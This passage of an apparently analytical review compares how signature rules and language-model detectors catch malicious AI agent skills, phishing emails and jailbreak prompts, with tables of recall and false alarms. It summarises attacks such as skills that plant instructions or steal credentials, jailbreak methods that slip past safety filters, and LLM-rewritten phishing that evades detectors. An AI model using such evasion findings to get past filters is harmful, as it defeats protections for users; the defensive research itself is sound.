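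| Cisco, model on | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Sentry, model on | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

Attacks in the instructions were the hardest for every scanner here. Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which had helped to verify these attacks, yet they missed 17% and 25% of them. Both did worst on skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, catching about a third. According to the detailed results from Guo, Jia and colleagues, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, although they write in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on them.

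Mixed attacks were surprisingly easy to detect, even for rules. In this set, they typically involve a download or a configuration file that a script then uses, leaving a visible chain that a scanner can match. The presentation skill with the backup script was less obvious, so the 72% probably overstates how well rules handle harm split between text and code.

The ranking changed on the 703 skills from registries. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, ahead of AI-Infra-Guard at 74.0%, while Cisco's scanner reached 98.2% with its model on. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most used the same trick of asking for a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99% of the skills that deliver malware, but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. The researchers began their search from public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies may have added signatures for these campaigns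 before the test. Signatures evidently work very well on copies of a known attack, with almost no false alarms, and registries receive many such copies.

### The same scanner with its model off and on

Two scanners can differ in their rules, thresholds and prompts as well as in whether they use a language model, so the cleanest comparison is between runs of the same scanner with and without the model. *MalSkillBench* reports two such pairs of runs. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds six, using Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector with small models. The test skills came from *MalSkillBench*, SkillTrustBench and a set of 157 malicious skills that other researchers had found in registries and confirmed by running them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) adds one pair, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

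| Scanner and model | Test set | Recall, off | Recall, on | False-positive rate, off | False-positive rate, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, Claude Haiku 4.5 | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 98.4% | 13.7% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, GPT-5.4-mini | *MalSkillBench* | 35.6% | 92.7% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, Gemma 4 E4B | *MalSkillBench* | 25.7% | 90.7% | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Cisco, Gemma 4 E4B | SkillTrustBench | 71.3% | 95.0% | 13.8% | 43.6% |
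| Cisco, Gemma 4 E4B | 157 registry skills | 7.2% | 81.5% | 4.4% | 26.4% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-4.1-nano | *MalSkillBench* | 47.8% | 63.8% | 20.7% | 27.2% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-4.1-nano | SkillTrustBench | 86.7% | 91.5% | 27.9% | 41.5% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-4.1-nano | 157 registry skills | 15.9% | 20.9% | 13.7% | 20.7% |
| Cisco, Qwen3 8B | 140 skills | 91% | 85% | 55% | 67% |

The false-positive rate rose in all nine pairs, and recall rose in eight. A scanner could raise both by flagging more skills at random, but it would then flag equal shares of the malicious skills that the rules had missed and the harmless ones that they had passed. In the first row, Sentry's model flagged a net 98% of those malicious skills and a net 11% of those harmless ones. For Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4-mini, the shares are 89% and 30%. Both models therefore distinguished malicious skills from harmless ones better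 than chance, Sentry's much better than Cisco's. SkillSpector's model added nothing useful on the 157 registry skills, where the shares are 6% and 8%.

The last row, where Cisco's scanner did worse with a language model, is weak evidence of what the model contributed, because Truong-Le and colleagues used different decision rules in the two modes. With the model off, they counted any alert as a verdict of "malicious", while with it on, they used the scanner's own judgement of whether the skill was safe. The first rule is very sensitive, which may be why the scanner caught 91% without a model here and only 36% in *MalSkillBench*. The sample is also small, and recall fell by only five skills. The results do show that adding a small model does not necessarily eliminate a scanner's false alarms.

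Cisco's scanner still raised many false alarms with larger models. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports tests with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Depending on the model, Cisco's scanner caught between 81% and 98% of the malicious skills and flagged between 39% and 59% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard, with the same five models, flagged between 14% and 24% of the harmless skills.

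The most direct evidence that the scanner's design causes the false alarms comes from a test in which Ou and colleagues gave Gemma 4 E4B a skill and simply asked for a verdict. On *MalSkillBench*, the model flagged 0.4% of harmless skills, compared with 46.0% when it ran inside Cisco's scanner, but it caught only 47% of the malicious ones. It caught 6 of the 157 registry skills. Three other small models raised similarly few false alarms on *MalSkillBench* but missed between 37% and 94% of the attacks.

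Their detector, SkillLite, is designed to raise recall while keeping the low false-positive rate. Fixed analysers first collect suspicious behaviour from all the files. The model then infers what the skill is for and judges whether that purpose requires the behaviour. With Gemma 4 E4B, SkillLite had a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 5% on *MalSkillBench*, and 74% and 5% on the registry skills. The developers tested their own tool, and Wenbo Guo is an author of both SkillLite and *MalSkillBench*. The comparison with the bare model is still informative because SkillLite uses the same model.

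The evidence a model receives can also change its verdicts unexpectedly. Truong-Le and colleagues built a detector and varied its inputs while keeping the same reasoning models.

| Evidence given to the models | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 68% | 35% |
| Content and static findings | 35% | 5% |
| Content and runtime findings | 79% | 8% |
| Content, static and runtime findings | 85% | 8% |

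Static findings alone led the detector to raise far fewer false alarms but halved its recall. Runtime findings improved both measures. However, the runtime findings included written comments and refusals from the agent that ran the skills, Claude Opus 4.8, which is more capable than the models giving the verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better model having read the skill.

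### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, describe a method similar to SkillLite's. It compares the capabilities that a skill declares, such as reading project files, with those that its code and instructions actually use. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then uses this comparison to classify the skill. If the evidence of danger is strong enough, a fixed rule marks the skill as malicious even when the model has classified it as safe.

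They tested the method on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. They compared it with the rule-based behavioural component of Cisco's scanner and with the same Claude model reading each skill once without the extracted evidence.

| Method | Recall, all 404 | False-positive rate | Recall, 44 real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 35% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 69% | 0.6% | 32% |
| Their method | 93% | 2.2% | 64% |

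The 93% was measured mostly on attacks that Wu and colleagues generated themselves, following methods published by other researchers. These 360 generated skills are much less varied than 360 separate attacks would be. Of these, 160 reuse 48 inserted instructions, and the other 200 combine each of 50 ordinary skills with each of four types of attack. A detector that handles one of these instructions or attack types well therefore gets credit for it many times.

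The other 44 are real attacks from the list of 157 registry skills. Most of the listed skills had disappeared, so the team could retrieve only 56, and it removed 12 that showed no malicious behaviour when run or read. The team's method caught 28 of the 44. With so few skills, its true recall on attacks of this kind could be from about 49% to 76%. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the count to 38 but lowered overall precision. Claude Opus 4.6 alone caught only 14.

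The rules caught three more of the real attacks than the model did by itself, but they raised 68 false alarms on the 410 harmless skills from the same source, while the model raised 2. The opposite happened when Cisco and Sentry added a model to their scanners, but the small models that Ou and colleagues asked directly behaved the same way. A model that reads a whole skill and gives one verdict tends to accept a plausible explanation. For example, one presentation skill contained a single disguised line that gave an outsider control of the computer. Two Claude models rated the skill safe, one on the grounds that the presentation features needed such code, and only the fixed rule caught it.

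### Harmless skills from unfamiliar sources

A detector can also do well because the test resembles its training data. For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged public collections of skills, removed duplicates and contradictory labels, and were left with 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They then trained detectors on some of the collections and tested them on others.

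The best detector caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the unfamiliar collections but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It is a linear classifier, not a language model, and is trained on counts of the words in a skill's instructions, with rare words given more weight. When training and test skills came from the same mix of collections, it flagged only 9.4% of the harmless skills. The classifier had apparently learned the writing style of each collection along with the signs of an attack, and treated harmless skills in an unfamiliar style as malicious.

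Three existing scanners, all running without a language model, did no better on the same skills.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco, model off | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, model off | 0% | 0.6% |

The two scanners that raised few alerts missed nearly all the malicious skills, and SkillFortify flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. Wang and colleagues made the test harder by giving the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, without the accompanying scripts, and by counting only high or critical alerts from Cisco's scanner. Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills when Truong-Le and colleagues gave it complete skills and counted any alert.

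These results don't show whether language-model detectors would also raise more false alarms on unfamiliar skills. The models in Cisco's and Sentry's scanners weren't trained on a particular skill collection, so they don't have the classifier's specific weakness. But the developers who wrote the scanners' prompts and rules had some idea of what a normal skill looks like, and the false-alarm rate of Cisco's scanner with Gemma still varied from 26% to 46% between test sets.

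### The price of each additional attack caught

The value of a model's extra catches depends on how rare malicious skills are. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a scan of 66,157 ClawHub skills with its own detector, SCS, which traces data flow across instructions and scripts. SCS flagged 2,473 skills, and reviewers confirmed 627 of them as malicious. If those 627 were the only malicious skills, the scan covered about 105 harmless skills for each malicious one.

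Suppose that a registry of this size used the scanners from *MalSkillBench*, with the recall and false-positive rates measured there.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 627 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, model off | 223 | 6,300 | 3.4% |
| Cisco, model on | 581 | 24,000 | 2.4% |
| Sentry, model off | 180 | 9,000 | 2.0% |
| Sentry, model on | 617 | 15,400 | 3.9% |

Turning on Cisco's model would catch 358 more malicious skills, with about 49 additional false alarms for each one. Turning on Sentry's would catch 437 more, with about 15 additional false alarms for each. Sentry's precision would rise, because its model increases recall by a larger factor than false alarms. All of this assumes that nobody has altered the skills to pass the scanner.

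The real number of false alarms per additional catch may be lower, because the harmless skills in *MalSkillBench*, like the harmless packages in the npm comparison, are the most popular ones. SCS flagged about 24% of the harmless skills in its benchmark, which also leaned towards popular skills, but at most 3% of those in the whole registry. If the other scanners' false-alarm rates fell in the same proportion, Cisco's model would raise about six false alarms for each additional catch, and Sentry's would raise two.

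The ratio of harmless to malicious skills can also change quickly. According to a Cisco report from March 2026 that Ou and colleagues cite, one campaign had placed more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the registry at the time. At that ratio of four harmless skills to each malicious one, about half of the alarms from Sentry's scanner would be correct, even at the higher false-positive rate.

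If a company checked 40 harmless skills before using them, Sentry's scanner would flag five or six with the language model off and nine with it on. The three or four extra reviews are worth it because the model raises recall from 29% to 98%. For a registry that must review thousands of alarms, a language-model design that raises fewer of them, such as SkillLite or the method of Wu and colleagues, may be better even if it misses more attacks.

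## Fixed test sets of phishing emails and jailbreak prompts

Phishing emails and jailbreak prompts consist mostly of ordinary language, so a language model should have a larger advantage over fixed patterns on them than on software. That advantage is hard to measure because public email collections leave out much of the evidence that working mail filters use, and the jailbreak studies discussed below include no signature tool.

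The most direct phishing comparison is in *PiMRef* (2025). It covers two widely used mail filters, SpamAssassin and RSpamd, which score emails by rules and sender reputation. It also covers trained classifiers and ChatSpamDetector, which uses GPT-4 to classify emails. The paper's own detector, PiMRef, uses a small language model to identify the organisation an email claims to come from and the action it requests. It then checks whether the sender's address belongs to that organisation.

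The phishing emails came from two collections, Nazario (2,053 emails from 2015 to 2023) and PhishPot (794 from 2023 and 2024). The 2,103 legitimate emails came from a third, CSDMC.

| Detector | Family | Recall, Nazario | Recall, PhishPot | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Rules and reputation | 2.5% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| RSpamd | Rules and reputation | 50.6% | 46.7% | 3.9% |
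| HelpHed (stacking) | Trained classifier | 91.5% | 86.3% | 14.6% |
| D-Fence | Trained classifier | 82.7% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| ChatSpamDetector | Language model | 36.6% | 100% | 9.9% |
| PiMRef | Small language model and lookup | 91.2% | 93.1% | 1.2% |

Whether GPT-4 beats a conventional filter depends on the collection of emails. It caught every phishing email in PhishPot, where the conventional filter RSpamd missed more than half, but it caught fewer than RSpamd in Nazario. It also raised more than twice as many false alarms as RSpamd. The PiMRef paper attributes GPT-4's mistakes to guessing whether a plausible address belongs to the organisation named, but that doesn't obviously explain why its results differ so much between two collections of real phishing.

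The developers also ran the detectors on 9,369 emails in three volunteers' inboxes, including 87 simulated phishing emails. GPT-4 caught 93% of the simulated ones, but only 7% of its alarms were correct, which means at least 1,100 false alarms, or about 12% of the legitimate mail. PiMRef caught all 87 with about 10 false alarms, and the university's filter caught 3. The developers wrote the simulated emails with the same procedure as their benchmark, which probably makes PiMRef look somewhat better than it is, but the difference in false alarms is too large to dismiss for that reason.

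### False alarms vary more than recall

Language models usually catch around 90% of the phishing in these tests, but their false-positive rates range from zero to over 40%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) reports an average recall of 94.5% and a precision of 68% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick. Together with the models' accuracy, these figures imply that about half of the emails were phishing and that the models flagged over 40% of the legitimate ones. If only 2% of incoming mail were phishing, fewer than one in twenty of their alarms would be correct.

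The language of an email can greatly affect how often a detector flags legitimate messages. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English, 17% in Chinese, 25% in Hindi and 31% in Bangla, while GPT-4o flagged 10% to 14%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so a recall of 89% would mean that a model caught eight of the nine. The false-positive rates are more reliable because they are based on more emails. Claude's false alarms would have risen from 4 in English to 52 in Bangla.

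The instructions matter at least as much. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, giving each model 10 different system prompts (the standing instructions that set its role). GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing with a prompt that prioritised security and 97% with one that prioritised efficiency. The best balance was 93.7% recall with a 3.8% false-positive rate. Once Litvak penalised high false-positive rates, only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and prompt still looked worth deploying.

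An operator may also be unable to set the threshold where it is needed. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned BERT model with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on 7,991 emails, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. They first used the usual method, choosing a threshold on a mixed validation set. They then tried a stricter method, which compares each new email's score with the scores of 2,000 separate legitimate emails. If k is the number of legitimate emails that score at least as high as the new one, the method raises an alarm only when (1 + k) / 2,001 is at most 1%, which means k can be no more than 19.

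| Detector | Recall, usual threshold | False-positive rate | Recall, stricter threshold | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

BERT produced 1,176 different scores, Claude only 11, and GPT-4o only 10. Large groups of emails therefore shared a score with Claude and GPT-4o, and no threshold could separate the emails within a group. With GPT-4o, the operator had to choose between a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate above the target. Averaging three runs at a higher randomness setting produced finer scores and raised recall to 73%, with 0.5% false positives, at three times the cost.

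If 2% of emails were malicious, precision at the usual thresholds would be about 71% for BERT, 54% for GPT-4o and 32% for Claude. However, BERT had an advantage because it was trained on emails from the same collections. The prompt also asked Claude and GPT-4o how likely each email was to be phishing, but the test counted ordinary spam as malicious, and spam made up 71% of the malicious class. Some of their misses may have been spam that they correctly rated as unlikely to be phishing.

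### Verdicts that change between runs

A single test run can hide inconsistency. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, written for the security-training organisation SANS, Bartell (2026) gave three public models the same 2,000 human-written emails, with identical prompts, in six runs. ChatGPT accepted the whole set but scored and categorised the emails very inconsistently. Microsoft Copilot processed fewer emails but was accurate and reliable on those it evaluated. Google's Gemini returned inconsistent, partial or malformed output.

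Copilot's accuracy depends on whether the emails it didn't judge are counted. Suppose a model judges 1,400 of 2,000 emails and gets 95% of them right. It has correctly judged only about two thirds of the full set, and the mail system must still decide what to do with the other 600. ChatGPT's inconsistency matters because attackers can send the same email many times. If the verdict changes from run to run, a sender who mails an identical email to 20 employees has 20 chances of getting it through.

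### What old email collections leave out

Near-perfect scores on public collections are little help in judging which detector is better. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models (LLMs) Versus Machine Learning (ML)*, Tarapiah, Abbas and colleagues (2025) pooled several collections and trained conventional classifiers and small language models on them. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, was over 98% accurate, and the small language model DistilBERT did almost as well.

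The task is so easy partly because phishing and legitimate emails usually come from different collections, each with its own style. Bista and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which collection an email came from, and it was right 97.7% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the collection, as the word-count classifier for agent skills apparently did.

On mail from another collection, CSDMC, D-Fence flagged 97% of the legitimate emails. It had learned to rely on the number of "Received" headers, the lines that mail servers add as they pass an email on, and that number differs between collections for reasons unrelated to phishing. Language models can pick up false cues too. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of emails from the energy company Enron, a standard source of legitimate mail. An auditing model flagged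 about 4% of them as containing text that could mislead a classifier. A model trained on this collection learned to treat unusual formatting as a sign of legitimacy.

Information missing from a test set affects mail filters more than language models. A deployed filter can check which server sent an email, whether the sender's domain authorised it and whether its links are known to be malicious. Many of the Enron emails in public collections have no headers, and an old phishing link may no longer be on blocklists. Old mail can also trigger rules for the wrong reason. In *PiMRef*, one of the rules RSpamd applied most often was for a date in the past, which any archived email might match.

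Generated emails have even less for a filter to check. RSpamd caught 42 of 14,672 spear-phishing emails (0.3%) that a language model had written for the PiMRef benchmark, while GPT-4 caught 76%. These emails had placeholder links and had never passed through a mail server, so RSpamd's rules had only the text to work with. It would probably catch a larger share of live phishing mail.

Language models also classify emails more accurately when given the missing details, according to Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B on 23,100 phishing, spam and valid emails, 3,300 of them real and the rest generated variants. With only the subject and body, Gemini marked 398 valid emails as phishing and 33 phishing emails as valid. Adding the sender, links and attachment names reduced these errors to 215 and 13. Qwen missed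 far more phishing, marking 1,190 phishing emails as valid without the extra details and 882 with them. But a language model had invented many of the details, following a rule that phishing emails must have deceptive domains, so part of the improvement came from that rule.

The models may also have seen the public emails during training. Qwen was less accurate on 300 private emails than on the public ones, which Toth and colleagues interpret as a sign of such contamination. The private emails could instead have been harder, although Gemini showed no similar drop. Old labels can also be wrong. One email labeled as phishing was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so a detector that correctly let it through would have been marked wrong.

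Most of the widely used phishing email collections predate 2010. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) gathered 3.8 million phishing emails over 13 months, some with embedded images, PDFs or calendar invitations. A test on body text alone does not measure how well a detector handles these.

Writing new emails for a test avoids contamination but can introduce other shortcuts. In Litvak's synthetic set, 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the domain that sent them, so prompts that told the model to look for a mismatch between the link and sender domains produced few false positives. The false-positive rate rose sharply on legitimate emails that link to other domains, as many real ones do when they point to a shared document or a meeting tool.

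### Jailbreak filters without a signature baseline

A signature for jailbreaks could be a list of forbidden words or a regular expression that matches the wording of a known attack. Simple statistical tests of the text also count as signatures here. The best known uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is, to detect the gibberish in some machine-generated attacks. A language model calculates the perplexity but does not judge what the prompt means.

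Neither of the two jailbreak studies considered here reports a signature baseline. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters, all built on language models. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, compared GPT-5 with and without a classification of jailbreak techniques in its instructions. Two studies are too few to establish how common this omission is, but neither shows how much a language model adds to signatures in detecting jailbreaks. It might add less than expected for some attacks, since Xin and colleagues note that many of the prompts were easy to recognise on manual inspection.

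Their test set pairs 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics, such as the history of bomb technology. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to the harmful requests and checked which prompts and answers each filter flagged. The methods targeted the chat model and did not use the filters' verdicts. The table shows recall on the prompts alone, and its averages cover the eight methods tested on GPT-4 Turbo.

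| Filter | Recall, plain harmful requests | Average recall, jailbreaks | Lowest and highest by method | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 77% | 57% | 1%, 100% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 76% | 39%, 100% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 69% | 24%, 100% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 40% | 0%, 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 97% | 93%, 100% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | >99% | 97%, 100% | 100% |

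The first two are moderation tools from OpenAI and Meta. InjecGuard and PromptGuard are classifiers trained to spot attacks on language models, and GradSafe examines a chat model's gradients. The last filter is o3, a general-purpose model instructed to look for harmful content.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight because some published figures contradict each other. For one jailbreak method, the OpenAI filter reportedly flagged 57% of the prompts on arrival but also let 50% through. The differences between methods are much larger than this discrepancy. For example, GradSafe caught 98% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts from one jailbreak method.

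### Caught by at least one filter

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested can be detected by at least one filter. PromptGuard alone almost guarantees this result, because it flagged nearly every prompt, including all the harmless ones.

Even without PromptGuard, the statement is based on the best filter for each technique, chosen after the results were known, so it does not give the recall of any one filter an operator could choose. InjecGuard, for example, caught every prompt from one method, where the OpenAI filter caught 1%, but only 24% of the prompts from another. An operator who doesn't know which technique an attacker will use would have to run several filters and block whatever any of them flags.

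Such a union also combines the filters' false alarms. With PromptGuard included, it would block every harmless request in the test. The other five filters together would flag at least 14% of them, if o3 also raised every false alarm the others did, and at most 43%, if no two filters flagged the same harmless request. If their errors were independent, they would flag about 36%. The true figure is probably below 36%, because the filters tend to react to the same sensitive words. Ordinary requests should also cause fewer false alarms than the ones in this test, which are deliberately close to harmful topics.

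For GPT-4 Turbo, o3's recall never fell below 93%, which is almost enough by itself to justify the conclusion. o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per item, or $9,600 per million, while LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds per item.

### Conversations with several turns

A harmful request spread over a conversation should be harder to detect, because each message can look harmless by itself. Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 such conversations, mostly in Italian, from 48 students who tried to break a chat model's restrictions. The conversations average three adversarial prompts each. The researchers argue that tests on single prompts miss this kind of attack, since the intent may become clear only late in the conversation.

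Crescendo, one of the methods Xin and colleagues tested, also works over several turns. LlamaGuard flagged 95% of its prompts to GPT-4o on arrival, o3 flagged 98%, the OpenAI filter 76% and InjecGuard 46%. Each figure is within about a point of the same filter's recall on plain harmful requests. Such close matches would be surprising if the filters had been given conversations that became harmful only gradually, so the request may have been more explicit in the text they received than it would be in a real conversation.

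Their results for the model's answers are less encouraging. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 43% of the Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o successful, but LlamaGuard flagged only 11% of the answers. If those ratings were right, LlamaGuard missed at least 74% of the harmful answers. The reasoning model o3 flagged 39%, much closer to the share of attacks rated successful.

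## Malware and phishing altered without feedback from the detector

The test sets described so far contain unaltered items. In other tests, researchers alter the items without feedback from the detector and compare recall before and after. If the changes preserve each item's purpose, a detector that judged only purpose would have the same recall on both versions, so the drop in recall measures how much the detector relies on surface form.

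Different detectors rely on different surface features. Renaming the variables in the prank package "crazy-thursday" would not affect a signature that matches its message, but it might change a language model's classification. A comparison between types of detector therefore holds only for the kind of change tested, and it is fair only if every detector is run on the same altered items.

Recall after a tested alteration is an upper limit on recall against an adaptive attacker, because that attacker can always use the same alteration. Recall could be lower if the attacker learns from the detector's verdicts and finds changes that nobody tested.

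### Two tests from 2024

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin on about 2,400 old spam emails, not all of them phishing. They ran the test once with full headers and once with only basic fields such as sender, subject and date. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the emails that SpamAssassin had caught.

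| | Full headers | Basic headers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before rewriting | 61.7% (1,457 of 2,361) | 9.0% (189 of 2,091) |
| Caught emails that passed once rewritten | 9.4% (107 of 1,135) | 73.7% (101 of 137) |
| Estimated recall after rewriting | 56% | 2.4% |

The last row is based on the assumptions that emails SpamAssassin had already missed would still get through, and that the emails GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite, about a fifth of the total, would have given similar results to the rest.

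The 73.7% is a share of the few emails that SpamAssassin had caught without full headers. Across all the spam, rewriting the text lowered recall by only 6 or 7 percentage points in both versions of the test, far less than removing the headers did. Josten and Weis report that 95.8% of the emails with basic headers got through in the end, but 1,902 of those 2,003 emails had passed before being rewritten.

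The rewriting did have an effect, however. A cruder alteration that changed only individual words got 6 of the 1,457 emails with full headers past the filter, and none of the 189 with basic headers.

*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested all three families on the same emails, using three mail filters (Gmail's own, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint), three trained classifiers and five language models. GPT-4o rewrote 400 phishing emails, mostly financial scams, in two versions, with more guidance for the second. It was instructed to write text that would pass detectors but received no verdicts from them. The test also included 400 harmless emails, which the researchers left unchanged.

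| Detector | Family | Caught, of 400: original | First rewriting | Second rewriting | False alarms, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Mail filter | 396 | 351 | 349 | 13 |
| SpamAssassin | Mail filter | 396 | 357 | 340 | 22 |
| Proofpoint | Mail filter | 399 | 373 | 376 | 32 |
| Naive Bayes | Trained classifier | 388 | 349 | 336 | 25 |
| SVM | Trained classifier | 390 | 343 | 318 | 21 |
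| Logistic regression | Trained classifier | 393 | 335 | 327 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 399 | 372 | 365 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 384 | 354 | 337 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Language model | 390 | 366 | 363 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | Language model | 396 | 381 | 367 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Language model | 386 | 324 | 311 | 18 |

These counts differ slightly from the published recall figures because the paper appears to have swapped the labels of the two classes. Only the phishing emails were rewritten, but in the paper the counts for harmless emails change after rewriting while those for phishing stay the same.

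With the second rewriting, average recall fell from 99% to 89% for the mail filters, from 98% to 82% for the trained classifiers and from 98% to 87% for the language models. On average, the language models lost about as much as the filters, but losses varied more among the language models than between the groups. Claude caught 27 fewer emails after rewriting, and Gemini 75 fewer. Proofpoint lost the least, 23 emails, but had the most false positives. The better language models had the lowest false-positive rates, at 1.5% to 2%, and this advantage over the filters is clearer than any advantage in resisting rewriting.

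None of the three filters is a pure signature tool. SpamAssassin, for example, combines rules with a statistical model of the words in an email. The test therefore doesn't show how far detection would have fallen with fixed patterns alone.

Even without feedback, an attacker gains from sending more than one version. GPT-4o missed 28 emails in the first rewriting and 35 in the second. An attacker who sent both versions would have got at least one past GPT-4o for 35 to 63 of the 400 emails, depending on how much the misses overlap.

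On a second collection of 1,200 emails, including 600 phishing emails from Nazario, average recall fell from 98% to 81% for the filters and from 94% to 72% for the classifiers. The table for the language models covers only 800 of the 1,200 emails, so they can't be compared with the filters and classifiers on the same items.

The recall levels are less trustworthy than the changes in recall. SpamAssassin caught 96% of the unaltered Nazario emails in this test, but only 2.5% of Nazario emails in *PiMRef* and 9% of the spam with basic headers in Josten and Weis's test. Different settings and versions of the emails may explain part of this very large gap.

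*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewriting phishing emails lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 4.2 points and that of three trained classifiers by 6.5 to 9 points. These figures match the accuracy results of Afane and colleagues on the first collection, so this later paper adds no new evidence, although it could be mistaken for a replication. The figures also understate the effect by half, because half of the emails used to calculate accuracy were harmless and unaltered.

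### Later tests on phishing

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own benchmark of ten detectors, has the widest later comparison. Three rewriting procedures started from the same 1,600 phishing messages, so differences between their results come from the rewriting. The survey reports these results as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines recall and false positives in one number, with 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

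The next table compares a light rewriting, mostly of individual words, with a freer one for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Family | Light rewriting | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Rules and statistics | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| RSpamd | Rules and reputation | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost | Trained classifier | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| PiMRef | Small language model and lookup | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ScamLLM | Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | 0.01 |
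| SecureNet | Fine-tuned language model | 0.74 | 0.46 |

SecureNet scored far higher than SpamAssassin on lightly rewritten messages, but the two were almost level on freely rewritten ones, because SecureNet's score dropped and SpamAssassin's rose. The fine-tuned language models were therefore more sensitive to the type of rewriting than the conventional filters. These results don't show how much either group lost compared with the original messages, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks signals available to a working mail system.

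Nine of the ten detectors also scored lower on machine-written content overall than on human-written content. SecureNet fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the two kinds of content came from different collections, which according to the survey could by itself explain part of the fall.

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) show how large such an effect can be in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They trained classifiers on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on emails from the same period and on later ones. Their best classifier's recall was 98.8% on emails from the same period and 90.1% on the later ones, although nobody had rewritten any of them. This fall of 8.7 percentage points is close to the falls that other studies attribute to rewriting. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*,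 a student poster by Liu and Stirewalt, reports a fall from 99.7% to 88.0% for the small language model DistilBERT. A test of rewriting is therefore convincing only if it compares the same emails before and after.

Toth and colleagues did use the same emails, and they tested a much newer model. Each of their 3,300 original emails has six generated variants, which differ in length and in the organisation they name. Qwen 2.5 72B was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate or up to 2 points better. The variants were not written to avoid detection, so this was a milder test than the ones from 2024. Still, the Gemini result shows that a change of wording does not necessarily reduce a capable model's accuracy.

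In the same data, Qwen's label often depended on an email's wording. When it saw only the subject and body, Qwen marked 1,190 phishing emails as valid. Only 43 of the original emails passed as valid in all seven versions, which accounts for at most 301 of those errors. The other 889 or more, about three quarters, were on emails that Qwen labelled differently in another version.

### Programs obfuscated during compilation

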